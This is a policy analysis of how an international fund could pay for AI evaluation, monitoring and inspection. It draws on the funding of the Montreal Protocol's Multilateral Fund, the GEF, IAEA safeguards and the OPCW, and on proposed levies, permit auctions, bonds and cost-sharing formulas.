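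The guideline prices make a large difference to the estimated cost. Most of the Fund's remaining work concerns HCFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and HFCs, their common replacements, which warm the climate. TEAP estimated that the HCFC work for 2027–2029 would cost $573 million based on the guideline prices, but $451 million based on what earlier manufacturing conversions had cost.

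The Executive Committee approves each plan. It has fourteen members, seven from Article 5 (recipient) countries and seven from the rest. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can approve a plan alone. An AI fund could copy this voting rule, but its members would first have to agree which countries belong in each group. China is a recipient under the ozone treaty and could hardly be one in an AI fund.

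An approved plan is funded in instalments under a multi-year agreement that sets targets. Before releasing an instalment, the Committee checks whether the country has met its targets and made progress with the work. HCFC plans hold back 10% of the money for refrigeration repair and servicing until the final year, so a country with a $2 million servicing plan would wait until then for the last $200,000. To receive the final instalments for a complete phase-out, a government must also describe in detail the laws and policies that will keep its later use within the treaty's limits. If it later asks to keep using a small permitted amount, its targets may change, but its grant does not increase.

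This works because the Fund buys something that officials can measure in kilograms. An AI fund could similarly count registered chips, inspected sites and submitted reports. Evaluation would be harder to measure, because a state could run every test on a list and learn little from the results.

### The Fund's budget

By December 2025 the Committee had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects, an average of roughly $420,000 each, and countries had completed 87% of them. The *Replenishment Report* (2023) from IGSD, an environmental policy institute, credits the Fund with much of the treaty's success. The money was surely important, but workable substitutes also existed for many of the chemicals, and AI regulators have no comparably convenient option.

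Governments set a new budget every three years, after TEAP estimates what countries need. The figures for 2024–2026 come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments reached a deal for the next period in Kigali on 7 November 2026.

| | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | $525.6M | $360M |
| Carried over from earlier periods | $428.7M | $335M |
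| Expected interest | $10.7M | None listed |
| **Total** | **$965M** | **$695M** |

Before adjusting for inflation, new contributions fell by almost a third, to their lowest level since the Fund's first three years. TEAP had estimated in May that countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. allAfrica's *Rwanda* gives a slightly lower range, $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as the latest estimate before the deal. The agreed budget covers 41% to 57% of that lower range. The Secretariat calls the package adequate, but many delegates thought it fell short of real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

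The high end of TEAP's range is questionable because it assumes that some countries will receive money early for HFC cuts not required until 2035, and that all 19 countries yet to ratify the HFC rules will do so by 2029. The low end is harder to dismiss. On the May figures, HCFC work, national ozone offices and the Fund's own support bodies would cost at least $580 million, leaving at most $115 million for HFCs. TEAP's lowest estimate for HFCs was $702 million.

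An AI treaty could therefore promise to cover all agreed incremental costs and still leave states with large bills, because the eligibility rule determines which costs a country may claim, while contributors decide separately how much money the fund has.

### How the Global Environment Facility pays for reporting

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) has financed environmental projects in developing countries since 1991 and serves several treaties, including those on climate and biodiversity. Its current funding period runs from July 2026 to June 2030, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. Before that period began, its council approved a $290.6 million package for 30 projects and programmes in 56 countries, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

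The GEF also pays agreed incremental costs, but ties them to global environmental benefits. A government that protects a forest for its own water supply pays for that protection itself, and the GEF pays for any extra work that benefits the rest of the world. A price per kilogram can't separate the two kinds of work. In 2006 the GEF's own evaluation office found widespread confusion about incremental costs and concluded that the calculations, as then done, added little to the projects. The GEF simplified its guidelines the following year. A fund for AI evaluation would have a similar problem, because protecting a country's own hospitals and protecting the rest of the world can require the same tests.

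Under the UN climate convention, developing countries can claim the agreed full cost of their required national reports. Hardly any government would write such a report for its own use, so paying the full cost replaces little domestic spending and avoids disputes over what the government would have spent anyway.

Governments also need people and data to produce a report. The 2015 climate conference in Paris created the Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency, which the GEF runs, to pay for them. It supports the institutions, training and tools a government needs to measure its emissions and track its climate plans from year to year. It is probably the closest existing example of a fund that pays for transparency itself.

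By 17 November 2026, countries had submitted 140 first reports under the Paris Agreement's transparency rules, and experts had finished reviewing 112, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). That document was a draft, and the climate summit ended without adopting it. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* attributes the deadlock to a dispute over fossil fuels, which does not affect the counts. The agreement has more than 190 parties, so dozens had still not submitted a first report, though these were due at the end of 2024. Some may not have been required to, because the poorest countries and small island states can report at their discretion. The totals do not show how many reports would have arrived without the Initiative's money.

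The Multilateral Fund has recently begun to pay for monitoring too. According to the Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026), the Committee set aside $9.25 million in July for three pilot projects that will measure controlled chemicals in the air, and approved $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running. This money helps other countries check whether emissions match what governments report, rather than reducing anyone's use of a chemical. Emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, do not match the reported figures.

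Despite the funding, governments at the November meeting in Kigali could not agree on arrangements for countries that might host further stations. EcoPortal reports that possible hosts worried about legal liability and the protection of their data. An AI fund would probably face stronger resistance, since a data centre's records can reveal what its customers are building. It would also lack a cheap outside check, because neighbouring countries cannot detect an undeclared training run by measuring gases in the atmosphere.

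### Metering a planned data centre

The incremental-cost rule suits some AI duties well. For example, a lower-income state may already plan to build a $40 million data centre when an AI agreement requires it to install $2 million of metering equipment, which records how operators use the chips, and to spend $0.5 million a year on inspections. Without the agreement, the state would still have built the centre, but without the meters or inspections. The fund therefore pays only for these additions, which cost $2.5 million in the first year and a total of $7 million over ten years.

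The agreement doesn't require anyone to build a data centre, so the $40 million is never a compliance cost, whether the state had already planned the centre or decided to build it later. Full-cost funding would pay the whole $47 million over ten years. Capacity-building money might cover the building but not the meters.

Even in this easy case, the ozone rules may not suit AI. The Multilateral Fund pays extra running costs only for a transition period. That is reasonable for a factory, which has finished the job once it has switched chemicals, but a data centre has to be inspected for as long as it runs. If the fund stopped after three years, it would have paid $3.5 million of the ten-year cost, and the state would have to pay the other $3.5 million. A state that could not afford the inspectors might stop sending them. An AI fund would have to pay for inspections indefinitely or agree from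 the start when the state will take over.

Ownership could also change how much the fund pays. If a foreign company owned 60% of the centre and the fund copied the ozone rule, the fund would pay $0.8 million of the $2 million for meters and the company would pay the rest. This seems fair, since a large cloud company can afford its own equipment. The fund would still pay the full cost of the inspectors, because they work for the state.

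An AI fund would first have to set a security standard and then look for the cheapest equipment that met it. Buying the most cost-effective option is good advice for foam factories, but an operator might be able to tamper with a cheap meter.

Some additions save money. Better metering, for instance, might reduce the operator's electricity waste. If it saved $0.1 million a year, the ten-year incremental cost would fall from $7 million to $6 million. Where savings are large, a loan may be enough. In July the Multilateral Fund approved $21.9 million for a revolving fund in Thailand and $22.3 million for one covering Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. Both finance energy efficiency, and repayments from one project will fund the next. Inspections and incident reports bring in no income to repay a loan, so they would still need grants.

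The largest cost could be compensation for computations that an agreement stops. The ozone list includes the cost of "enforced idleness" for factories that lose their use. If an international body paused a training run and left the chips idle for six months, their owner might ask for compensation on the same grounds. But the owner could rent the chips to someone else, so the fund would have good reason to refuse or to deduct that income. Negotiators would do better to settle this in the treaty than to leave it to a committee after the first pause.

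### Why an evaluation institute has no clear baseline

Suppose the state opens an evaluation institute that costs $5 million a year. Its staff run the safety tests the agreement requires, but they also check hospital software, advise ministries on purchases and investigate fraud. The state would want some of this work even without the agreement. Nobody can observe how much it would have paid for, so the fund's share depends almost entirely on what one assumes about that amount.

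| What would have happened without the agreement | Incremental cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| The state would have opened no institute | $50M |
| It would have run a smaller institute for $3M a year | $20M |
| It would have opened the same institute three years later | $15M |
| No institute, but the new one saves the government $1M a year on bad purchases | $40M |

Each row applies the formula correctly. Better accounting would not show which row is true, because the baseline is a hypothetical government decision. Even the ministers may not know what they would have decided, since an election, a scandal over a faulty benefits system or a neighbour's new institute could each have changed their minds.

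The two kinds of work also share costs. Suppose an institute for domestic needs alone would cost $4 million a year, one for treaty duties alone would also cost $4 million, and one that does both would cost $5 million. The treaty work then costs $1 million if it is counted as an addition to the domestic institute, or $4 million if it is counted first. The $3 million difference pays for the director, the offices and the secure computers, which both kinds of work need. If the fund paid half of that sum, its bill would be $2.5 million, which may be a fair agreement but would not be a measurement of what the treaty work costs.

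The rule also gives governments a reason to delay, because a state that had already budgeted for an institute could claim less than one that had waited.

A fund could avoid most of these arguments by not using a baseline for institutes. It could pay a flat grant for a small national team and an agreed price for each test or report the treaty requires. The Multilateral Fund similarly supports national ozone offices through a separate budget line for "institutional strengthening". A flat grant will be too large for some states and too small for others, but for a team that costs about $1 million a year, hiring consultants to correct these errors would probably cost more than the errors themselves.

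A shared testing unit is easier to classify. No state would have set up such an international unit for its own hospitals, so its baseline is close to zero and a fund could pay for all of it. In the earlier example of twenty states, the unit and its tests cost $11 million a year. Tests in local languages are harder to classify because they help a state meet its duties and also improve services that its citizens use. Agreeing on a price for each test set would again be simpler than trying to split the cost between those two purposes.

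The comparison with climate policy has some support at the UN. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* quotes a UN statement that the costs of climate action fall unevenly and that poorer countries need international help with them. The article also warns that competition between the United States and China may make both less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate. A sensible rule on which costs the fund covers would not make them more willing.

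### Inflated baselines, slow approval and hardware without institutions

A state that wants more money has an incentive to misdescribe its baseline, for example by claiming that it had not planned an institute or that the meters were not already in the building plans. The ozone treaty limits this by setting baselines with a formula. For most developing countries, the HFC baseline is their average use in 2020–2022 plus 65% of their older HCFC baseline, an allowance for industries that were still switching from HCFCs to HFCs.

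A formula can also provide more money than a country needs. TEAP found that HFC production in China and India was already well below the levels their next targets allow. It concluded that neither country would need investment money for its producers in 2027–2029, only funds to prepare plans, so the slack in the baseline did not lead to a large payment. The protection against overpayment looks weaker for consumption. TEAP's model prices the 65% allowance as if it were all used in repair and servicing, so part of the estimated need is based on the formula instead of recorded HFC use.

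An AI fund would have fewer records to work from. It could require plans to appear in published budgets, building permits or signed contracts from before the negotiations began. This would work for data centres, which need land and a lot of electricity and are hard to plan in secret. It would work less well for institutes, which may at first be mentioned only in a minister's speech.

Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for ozone. The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee held its 97th meeting in December 2025 and its 98th in July 2026. At the pace the UN's scientific panel reported, AI agents could improve a great deal between meetings, so a plan that just missed one could be out of date by the next. The fund has also struggled to commit its money on time. Governments asked it to commit the whole 2024–2026 budget by the end of 2026 where possible, but $335 million will carry over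 into the next period. Slow approval may not be the only reason, since governments sometimes pay late and countries can be slow to ratify new rules or prepare plans.

In the Fund's defence, a country does not start again at every meeting, because a multi-year agreement gives it a timetable and a fairly predictable income. The Committee can also deal with many requests at once, and in July it approved 149 projects and activities for 93 countries. Ozone targets are known years in advance, which makes slow planning tolerable. An AI fund could copy the multi-year agreements but let states change the tests within an approved budget. Its secretariat could approve small standard grants between meetings. Recipients and donors would then have less control over individual payments, so they would probably insist on a low ceiling on these grants.

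The last complaint is that funds buy equipment for countries that cannot enforce the rules. Desai and Mathur, in *Market-based instruments for the implementation of the Montreal Protocol in developing countries*, argue that the Multilateral Fund could achieve larger reductions for the same money. They want countries to have national controls, with enforceable limits on how much of a controlled chemical each firm can use. Without such limits, the Fund could convert one factory while a competitor expanded its use of the same chemical.

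The Fund's current rules partly address this criticism. The Fund finances national plans with country-wide targets, and it asks for a description of laws and policies before the last payments for a complete phase-out. According to allAfrica, UNEP's deputy head says the Fund has also invested millions of dollars in reporting systems, regulation and institutions. TEAP's estimate for 2027–2029 includes $129 million for institutional strengthening and standard activities, or about 7% to 10% of the total. National offices would receive only part of this, because it also covers the Fund's secretariat and the agencies that carry out its projects.

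For AI, more of the spending should go to institutions. Meters in a data centre are of little use if no official can read the records or has the authority to demand them. The first instalment could pay for a law, a responsible authority and a few trained staff, and the fund could release money for meters once these were in place. However, a data centre might open in the meantime, and fitting meters to a running site might well cost more than installing them during construction. For sites already being built, the fund may therefore have to pay for institutions and meters at the same time.

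## Where the money would come from

A fund that pays inspectors' salaries needs money every year for as long as the agreement lasts. Suppose governments want one that can spend $300 million a year on AI evaluation, monitoring and reporting. That is somewhat more than the about $232 million a year the Multilateral Fund will have for 2027–2029. Governments could pay from their own budgets, charge the technology industry or borrow. Raising $300 million once would probably be easier than raising it every year while preventing the largest contributors from deciding what the fund does.

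### How the IAEA charges its members for inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. These inspections, known as safeguards, are probably the closest parallel to inspections of data centres. Member governments pay for safeguards mainly through assessed contributions, which each owes under an agreed formula.

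The formula starts from the UN's scale, which depends mainly on national income. Every UN member pays at least 0.001% of the budget, and the least developed countries (a UN category of especially poor states) pay at most 0.01% each, according to UNIDO, a UN agency that uses the same scale. The largest payer, the United States, pays 22%. The IAEA has fewer members than the UN, so its staff must adjust the rates to add up to 100%. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the top rate at 25%, leaves the 21 lowest at 0.001% and multiplies all the others by about 0.962. Germany's rate therefore falls from 5.692% in the United Nations' *Barème des quotes-parts pour la répartition des dépenses* to about 5.48%.

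For 2026, the IAEA proposed to collect about €172 million for safeguards and €267 million for its other work. A least developed country assessed at the maximum share of 0.01% would owe roughly €40,000 in total.

The formula does not depend on how much nuclear material a state has. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, compared what states paid with what it cost to inspect them. Iran's inspections cost about €12.1 million more than Iran contributed, while Italy, which has no nuclear power programme, paid millions more than its inspections cost. Findlay treats such gaps as inequities. He thinks all states should ideally share the cost fairly, because they all benefit from the peace and security that safeguards help to protect.

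### Why poorer members had a discount and lost it

The cost of IAEA safeguards rose sharply after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Developing countries complained that they were paying to inspect an industry that mostly belonged to rich countries. In 1971 the IAEA's board agreed to "shield" poorer members from part of the cost. Lower-income states could make the same complaint about paying for AI inspections.

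The IAEA's *Revised Arrangements for the Assessment of Members' Contributions* sets out the version of shielding that members adopted in 1995. A shielded state paid half its normal rate for safeguards and nothing towards increases above inflation. States qualified if their income per person was less than a third of the average in the fifteen richest members, unless they were among the ten largest payers. Richer members made up the difference.

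By then the original complaint was much weaker, because nearly every state had come under safeguards and China and several other Asian economies had become much richer. In 2000, members froze the list and agreed to end the discount over 7 to 25 years, with the longest period for the least developed countries (IAEA, *The Financing of Safeguards*, 2000). The phase-out began in 2006.

Findlay describes some odd results of freezing the list. In 2015 the shielded states together saved a little over €6.1 million, and almost €1.8 million of this went to China, the world's second-largest economy. Greece lost its discount in 2012 and could not get it back despite a steep fall in income. Congo and Papua New Guinea joined too late to receive the discount, although they were poorer than most states that had it.

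In 2026 only the least developed countries still pay less than their full rate for safeguards. They pay 88% of it, which saves a country at the 0.01% ceiling about €2,000 a year. A discount for the poorest members therefore costs the others little, and an AI fund could easily afford one. The earlier discount for large middle-income economies was the expensive one. An AI fund should recalculate eligibility every few years so that a state whose income falls can regain its discount.

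### Dues that arrive late or not at all

Members have a legal duty to pay assessed contributions, but nobody can force a large state to do so. The United States and China must together pay 45% of the IAEA's budget, and both increasingly pay late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. The only sanction is that a member more than two years behind loses its vote, so a government can stay a year behind indefinitely and keep voting.

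In practice this sanction falls mostly on poor countries. Findlay lists Cambodia, Liberia and Sierra Leone among the eleven states liable to lose their votes in September 2015. Their debts hardly affected the budget, whereas late American payments repeatedly left the IAEA short of cash. The United States has paid at least eight months late since the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration delayed the payment for a one-time budget saving. Returning to the normal schedule would require paying twice in one year.

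The problem has since become much worse. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put unpaid contributions to the IAEA at €124.2 million, almost a third of what members owed for 2025. According to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the IAEA's director general said in June 2026 that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not yet paid.

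The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the treaty banning them, is in similar trouble. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reports that in November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget. By October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for 2026. The OPCW had already used up its €8 million reserve and planned to pause operational activities in December, including help for countries with weak institutions.

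Fifty-seven member states owed the UN $1.87 billion at the end of September 2025, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions* (2025). The United States owed $1.5 billion, and the 51 smallest debtors together owed $37 million, about 2% of the total. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 the Secretary-General warned of "imminent financial collapse".

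The shortage was made worse by an old rule that required the UN to return unspent money to its members, even when the money was unspent because they had paid late. The General Assembly agreed in June to end this practice, according to Devex's *The UN is reinventing its finances*. An AI fund should keep its surpluses from the start. If the United States owed 22% of a $300 million budget, the fund would need a $66 million reserve to cover one year without the American payment. Relative to budget, that is about twice the reserve the OPCW had.

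Members in financial difficulty need different treatment. Curl suggests that an AI organisation follow the example of CERN, the physics laboratory, which temporarily suspended Greece's fees during the Greek debt crisis. He would also penalise members that neither pay nor agree to a payment plan, for example by withholding the organisation's model evaluations. That penalty would work on a state that relied on the evaluations, but less well on the United States, which has its own testers.

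### Voluntary money and what donors get for it

The IAEA also has a technical cooperation fund, which helps members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and industry. Developing countries have long wanted it in the regular budget, so that all members would have to pay. The main donors refuse, arguing that aid should be voluntary. They also worry that recipients would hold up the inspection budget until they got more aid.

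Since 1981, members have followed a compromise in which payments are voluntary but each member has a target based on the UN scale. Findlay calls these "assessed voluntary contributions" paradoxical, yet they worked surprisingly well. In 2013 the fund received 92.7% of its target, and the regular budget received 92.8% of what members owed. A target that governments took seriously was apparently about as effective as a legal duty. However, these figures predate the recent cuts in aid, and 2014 was already weaker, at 89.5%.

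Many recipients regularly miss their targets without penalty. Recipients other than the least developed countries are also supposed to pay 5% of the cost of each project, at least half of it before the IAEA signs the contracts. Approved projects that the fund cannot afford go on a waiting list, and donors choose the ones they want to fund.

AI treaty negotiators would probably have the same argument. Rich countries might accept compulsory payments for monitoring chips but insist that funding evaluation institutes is development aid. The institutes would then depend on voluntary funding, even if the treaty required states to have them.

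Voluntary money now also pays for some of the IAEA's core work. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, reports that the regular budget was to supply only 57% of the agency's funds in 2024–2025, with most of the rest coming from voluntary contributions. Findlay found that donors often tie such money to projects they choose, which distorts the agency's priorities. Voluntary money also pays only for one-year contracts, which many good experts will not move to Vienna for. Testers of advanced AI systems would be even harder to hire on such terms because they have better offers elsewhere.

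The IAEA does not use voluntary contributions to pay inspectors' salaries, according to WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*. This protects inspectors from donor influence, but it makes their number depend on a regular budget that members refuse to increase. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* includes no increase, even for inflation, although demand for the agency's services is rising.

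Donors can influence an organisation without attaching any conditions. Over 75% of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions, and Curl notes that some observers thought the organisation was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency because it feared losing Chinese money. That motive is hard to prove, but suspicion alone would damage an AI evaluator, whose reports are only useful if people believe them. Curl concludes that an AI organisation should be able to carry out its core functions even if it lost every voluntary contribution.

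He also passes on three rules from the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. Every project should have a minimum number of donors, no donor should pay more than a set share, and the organisation should decide in advance which conditions it will accept. With a 20% limit, a voluntary fund of $300 million would need at least five donors, none giving more than $60 million. For an AI fund, a sensible fourth rule would bar developers from choosing which models or countries their donations pay to test.

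### When the state under inspection pays

Under Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that held chemical weapons pays to destroy them. It also pays for the inspectors who verify their storage and destruction, unless the treaty's Executive Council decides otherwise. A country that never had chemical weapons does not have to share these costs, though it still pays assessed contributions towards the OPCW's other work.

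Making states pay to remove their own weapons seems fair, since they created the danger. But it depends on those states being able and willing to pay. In Syria, inspectors have found large quantities of undeclared weapons since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW's deployments there, which are partly funded by voluntary contributions, are among the activities it planned to pause, The Times of Israel reports.

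Applied to AI, the rule would require states to pay for inspections of the most advanced models trained on their territory. They could afford this more easily than Syria could, because advanced AI brings in money, unlike chemical weapons. They would also have to pay for longer, since chemical weapons inspections end when the stockpile is gone, whereas developers will go on training new models.

Charging for each inspection would also give a state a reason not to declare a data centre. Chemical stockpiles raise the same problem, but smaller data centres are far more common and have ordinary uses. Charging developers a flat yearly fee, regardless of how often inspectors visit, would weaken the incentive to leave data centres undeclared.

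### A levy on technology transactions

The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on AI finance, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), proposes that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". The money would go to the proposed Global Fund for AI, which is meant for capacity-building in general. The report does not define the relevant transactions, but their total value is what determines the income:

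- At 0.05%, a levy needs $600 billion of transactions a year to raise $300 million.
- At 0.01%, it needs $3 trillion.

The customer would hardly notice a donation of one to five cents on a $100 purchase, but the platform might. If it passes most of the $100 to a seller and keeps a $15 fee, a five-cent donation is a third of one percent of its revenue. Companies with thin margins would therefore have a reason to stay out. If platforms with a third of the $600 billion stayed out, the fund would receive $200 million.

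The UN report models its levy on the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year, which is less than half of what this AI fund would need. The comparison also makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because the report explicitly describes its levy as a donation. Governments that take part in the ticket scheme require the charge by law, so an airline cannot opt out when profits fall. The report also cites universal service funds, through which telecommunications companies help extend networks to people the market does not reach, but these usually rest on a legal obligation too.

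A small consortium of donors would have considerable influence because its members could leave together. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but it would need legislation in each country where the platforms operate.

Shea (2006), in *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT*, proposed a compulsory version for nuclear inspections. He calculated that a 1% surcharge on the cost of generating nuclear power would raise $700 million a year in the United States alone, when the world was spending $120 million on nuclear verification. Shea preferred a percentage to a fixed amount because the income would keep up with inflation without renegotiation. A percentage charge on cloud computing would have the same advantage, but if the price of computing fell faster than its use grew, the income would shrink while inspectors still had as many sites to visit.

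Shea also suggested that exporters of nuclear plants supply the inspection equipment as part of the sale. AI chip sellers could likewise include meters with their hardware, which would reduce the fund's costs. But they would probably raise their prices, so lower-income buyers would still pay for the meters.

### Permit auctions and audit fees

Joel Christoph's World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes a system modelled on the EU's carbon market. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would need permits for their share, which they could trade. The revenue from auctioning the permits could pay for audits and evaluation in countries that lack the capacity.

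The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and set a multiplier, so a developer with strong protection against misuse would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

Christoph gives no permit price and does not estimate the revenue. If the regulator sold enough permits for 100 runs the size of GPT-4's, or 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in total, it would have to charge an average of $3 million per run to raise $300 million. A developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would pay $1.5 million for such a run, and one with a multiplier of 2 would pay $6 million.

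The permit price would not stay at $3 million. Christoph recalls that the EU at first issued too many carbon permits and their price crashed, although covered emissions have since fallen by about 47%. A similar crash would force an AI fund that relied on auctions to dismiss inspectors. The fund's income could also fall if the policy worked, because developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits, and the price would drop unless the regulator tightened the limit. A minimum auction price and a reserve built up in years of high income would help.

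Christoph acknowledges that developers might split a run into pieces to stay below the threshold. A larger difficulty for funding work in lower-income countries is that each government might sell permits to its own developers. Nearly all the revenue would then go to the American and Chinese treasuries, and an auditor in Ghana would receive none of it unless both governments agreed to pass some on. A treaty could require them to do so, but the payments would then be assessed contributions drawn from auction revenue, and the larger payers could pay late.

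Audit fees are simpler but bring in less. Curl estimates that they would raise $10 million a year, only a thirtieth of the $300 million fund. To fill the whole fund, the 45 companies in his estimate would have to pay about $6.7 million each, far more than the audits would cost. But fees could plausibly pay for most of one shared testing unit, which cost $11 million including its tests in the earlier example of twenty states.

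Other organisations earn a substantial part of their income this way. Curl reports that the International Organization for Standardization received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on sales of its standards, and that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) planned to cover about a fifth of its 2024 budget with income from publications, filing fees and similar sources. Unlike most of their customers, an AI developer has a stake in whether it passes an audit, so it should pay a fixed fee to the fund and have no say in who carries out the audit.

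### Bonds and debt swaps

Bonds would make money available sooner. The UN report's model is the vaccine bonds that support Gavi, an alliance that pays for immunisation in poorer countries. Governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, acting as treasurer, arranges the sale of bonds backed by these pledges, and Gavi receives the proceeds immediately. The governments' payments repay the bondholders over time. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

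The pledges are still the only source of money. Suppose governments promise an AI fund $300 million a year for ten years, and investors want 4% interest. Bonds could raise about $2.4 billion at once. The other $570 million or so would go to investors as interest, and the fund would receive nothing from those pledges in later years.

Using bonds to raise money early can be a good bargain for vaccines, because a child immunised now stays protected. For AI, it depends on what the fund buys. Early money could pay for secure laboratories, registers and training before the agreement takes effect. It would be less suitable for inspectors' salaries, which must be paid every year. Computing equipment may be obsolete long before governments finish paying for it, though the UN report considers bonds particularly suitable for data centres.

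Bonds backed by binding government pledges protect a fund from donors changing their minds. A government that dislikes an evaluation cannot easily withhold a payment it has pledged. But because the pledges are binding, finance ministries may not want to sign them for a technology that could look entirely different in ten years.

In a debt swap, a creditor government cancels some of what a poorer country owes, and that country spends an equivalent amount on AI capacity at home, so no money would go into the fund. The UN report suggests tying the relief to milestones such as a minimum of computing equipment or a certain number of trained professionals. If a creditor cancelled a $5 million payment due this year, the country could spend that sum on a national testing unit. For swaps to replace the whole $300 million, creditors would have to forgo that much in repayments every year.

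A debt swap helps most when the country would otherwise have repaid the debt. If it was going to default anyway, the creditor gives up little, and the country has to find $5 million that it would not otherwise have spent. The countries with large debts to willing creditors may not be those with the most AI duties. Since the creditor negotiates the terms, it could favour its own companies' equipment.

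### Dividing $300 million among states

If governments pay directly, they need a formula for dividing the cost. The UN scale is the obvious starting point because it already exists. Curl prefers a formula linked to what members gain. The International Maritime Organization charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. The AI equivalent would be a state's share of AI computing.

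The table compares the UN scale, which gives China about 20%, with shares of computing. The computing shares are from the UN scientific panel's July report, about 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

| Payer | By the UN scale | By share of AI computing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $66M | $225M | +$159M |
| China | $60M | $45M | −$15M |
| All other states | $174M | $30M | −$144M |

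The United States would pay more under the computing formula than under the UN scale, while China would pay a quarter less. Most of the savings would go to rich countries with comparatively few AI chips. Germany, for example, would owe $17 million under the UN scale. Under the computing formula, it would owe about $3 million if the other states divided their $30 million in proportion to their UN rates, though its actual share of computing may differ.

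Poor states would gain very little because they already owe so little. Under the UN scale, a least developed country would pay at most $30,000 of the $300 million, while South Africa, a much larger economy, would pay about $750,000.

Some lower-income states could even pay more. If a state pays 0.1% under the UN scale but hosts 1% of the world's AI computing, all owned by a foreign company, its bill would rise from $300,000 to $3 million. Shipping has the same problem, because a tonnage formula charges the country where a ship is registered. Liberia, one of the world's poorest countries, is among the maritime organisation's largest payers because so many foreign owners register their ships there. Liberia at least earns registration fees in return. An AI formula should count computing where the owner is based, or let the host pass the charge on to the owner.

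Curl recommends a ceiling on any member's payment, but that would remove most of the difference between the computing formula and the UN scale. With a limit of 22%, the United States and China would each pay $66 million under the computing formula, leaving $168 million for everyone else, almost the same as under the UN scale. The computing formula would make much difference only if the United States agreed to pay a far larger share than the largest payer does at the UN.

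A charge per chip would also rely on figures that states would have a financial reason to understate. A state might well leave some chips off the register, which the fund is supposed to help make reliable. National income statistics have their faults, but few governments would underreport the size of their economies to save on UN dues.

### The case for charging developers and their home states

Developers of advanced AI earn money from it and create the risks that evaluators look for, while a country that only uses AI models has little control over either. Developers can also afford to pay. $300 million split among the five to ten very large companies that Belfield thinks matter is $30 million to $60 million each. According to Curl, the biggest technology companies were already planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in 2024.

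The political objections are much stronger than the financial one. The US executive order of June 2026 rejects mandatory licensing even at home, so a compulsory payment to a foreign fund seems unlikely to pass Congress soon. Lawmakers could reasonably ask why American companies should pay for inspectors in countries where they train no models. One answer is that other developers might train models in those countries' data centres.

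A fund that took most of its money from one country would also depend on that country's willingness to pay. If the United States withheld its whole share, the fund would have $234 million left under the UN scale but only $75 million under the computing formula. The computing formula, which looks fairer, would give the most influence to the US government, which already pays several organisations late. Charging the companies directly would not entirely solve this problem, since their government could forbid them to pay.

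There is also a case for every country paying something. Findlay wanted to end the nuclear discount, except for the least developed countries, partly to show that all states benefit from safeguards and must help pay for them. The same reasoning applies to an AI fund. Members that contribute nothing would have little reason to care whether the fund spends money well, and paying members would have an excuse to ignore them.

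A workable compromise might be to pay permanent staff from assessed contributions on the UN scale, with a discount for the poorest members, and to charge developers for the tests. Developers would need something in return. Christoph suggests that coalitions of countries recognise each other's audits. If twenty countries accepted one evaluation, a developer could pay a single fee to the fund instead of dealing with twenty regulators. It might do so willingly, without an act of Congress, if the twenty markets together were worth more to it than the fee.

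## The proposed UN Global Fund for AI and other existing funds

The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI would help poorer countries acquire computing power, data, models and skills. Secretary-General António Guterres wants it to raise $3 billion. By December 2026 governments had not set it up, and none appears to have publicly pledged money to it. Even if governments did contribute, evaluators and inspectors might receive little of the money, because the plan sets nothing aside for them.

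### From an advisory report to a $3 billion target

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, proposed a Global Fund for AI to help every country reach at least a basic level of AI capacity and so "put a floor under the AI divide". The report concluded that no existing global fund had both the size and the mandate to do this. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which pools money for the Sustainable Development Goals, had little AI expertise, struggled to raise private money, and did not always pay governments directly.

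In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments asked Guterres for voluntary financing options that took the advisory body's recommendation into account, but they did not promise to choose any of them. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a progress page for this request, lists a single milestone, the submission of his report on the options, and marks it as completed.

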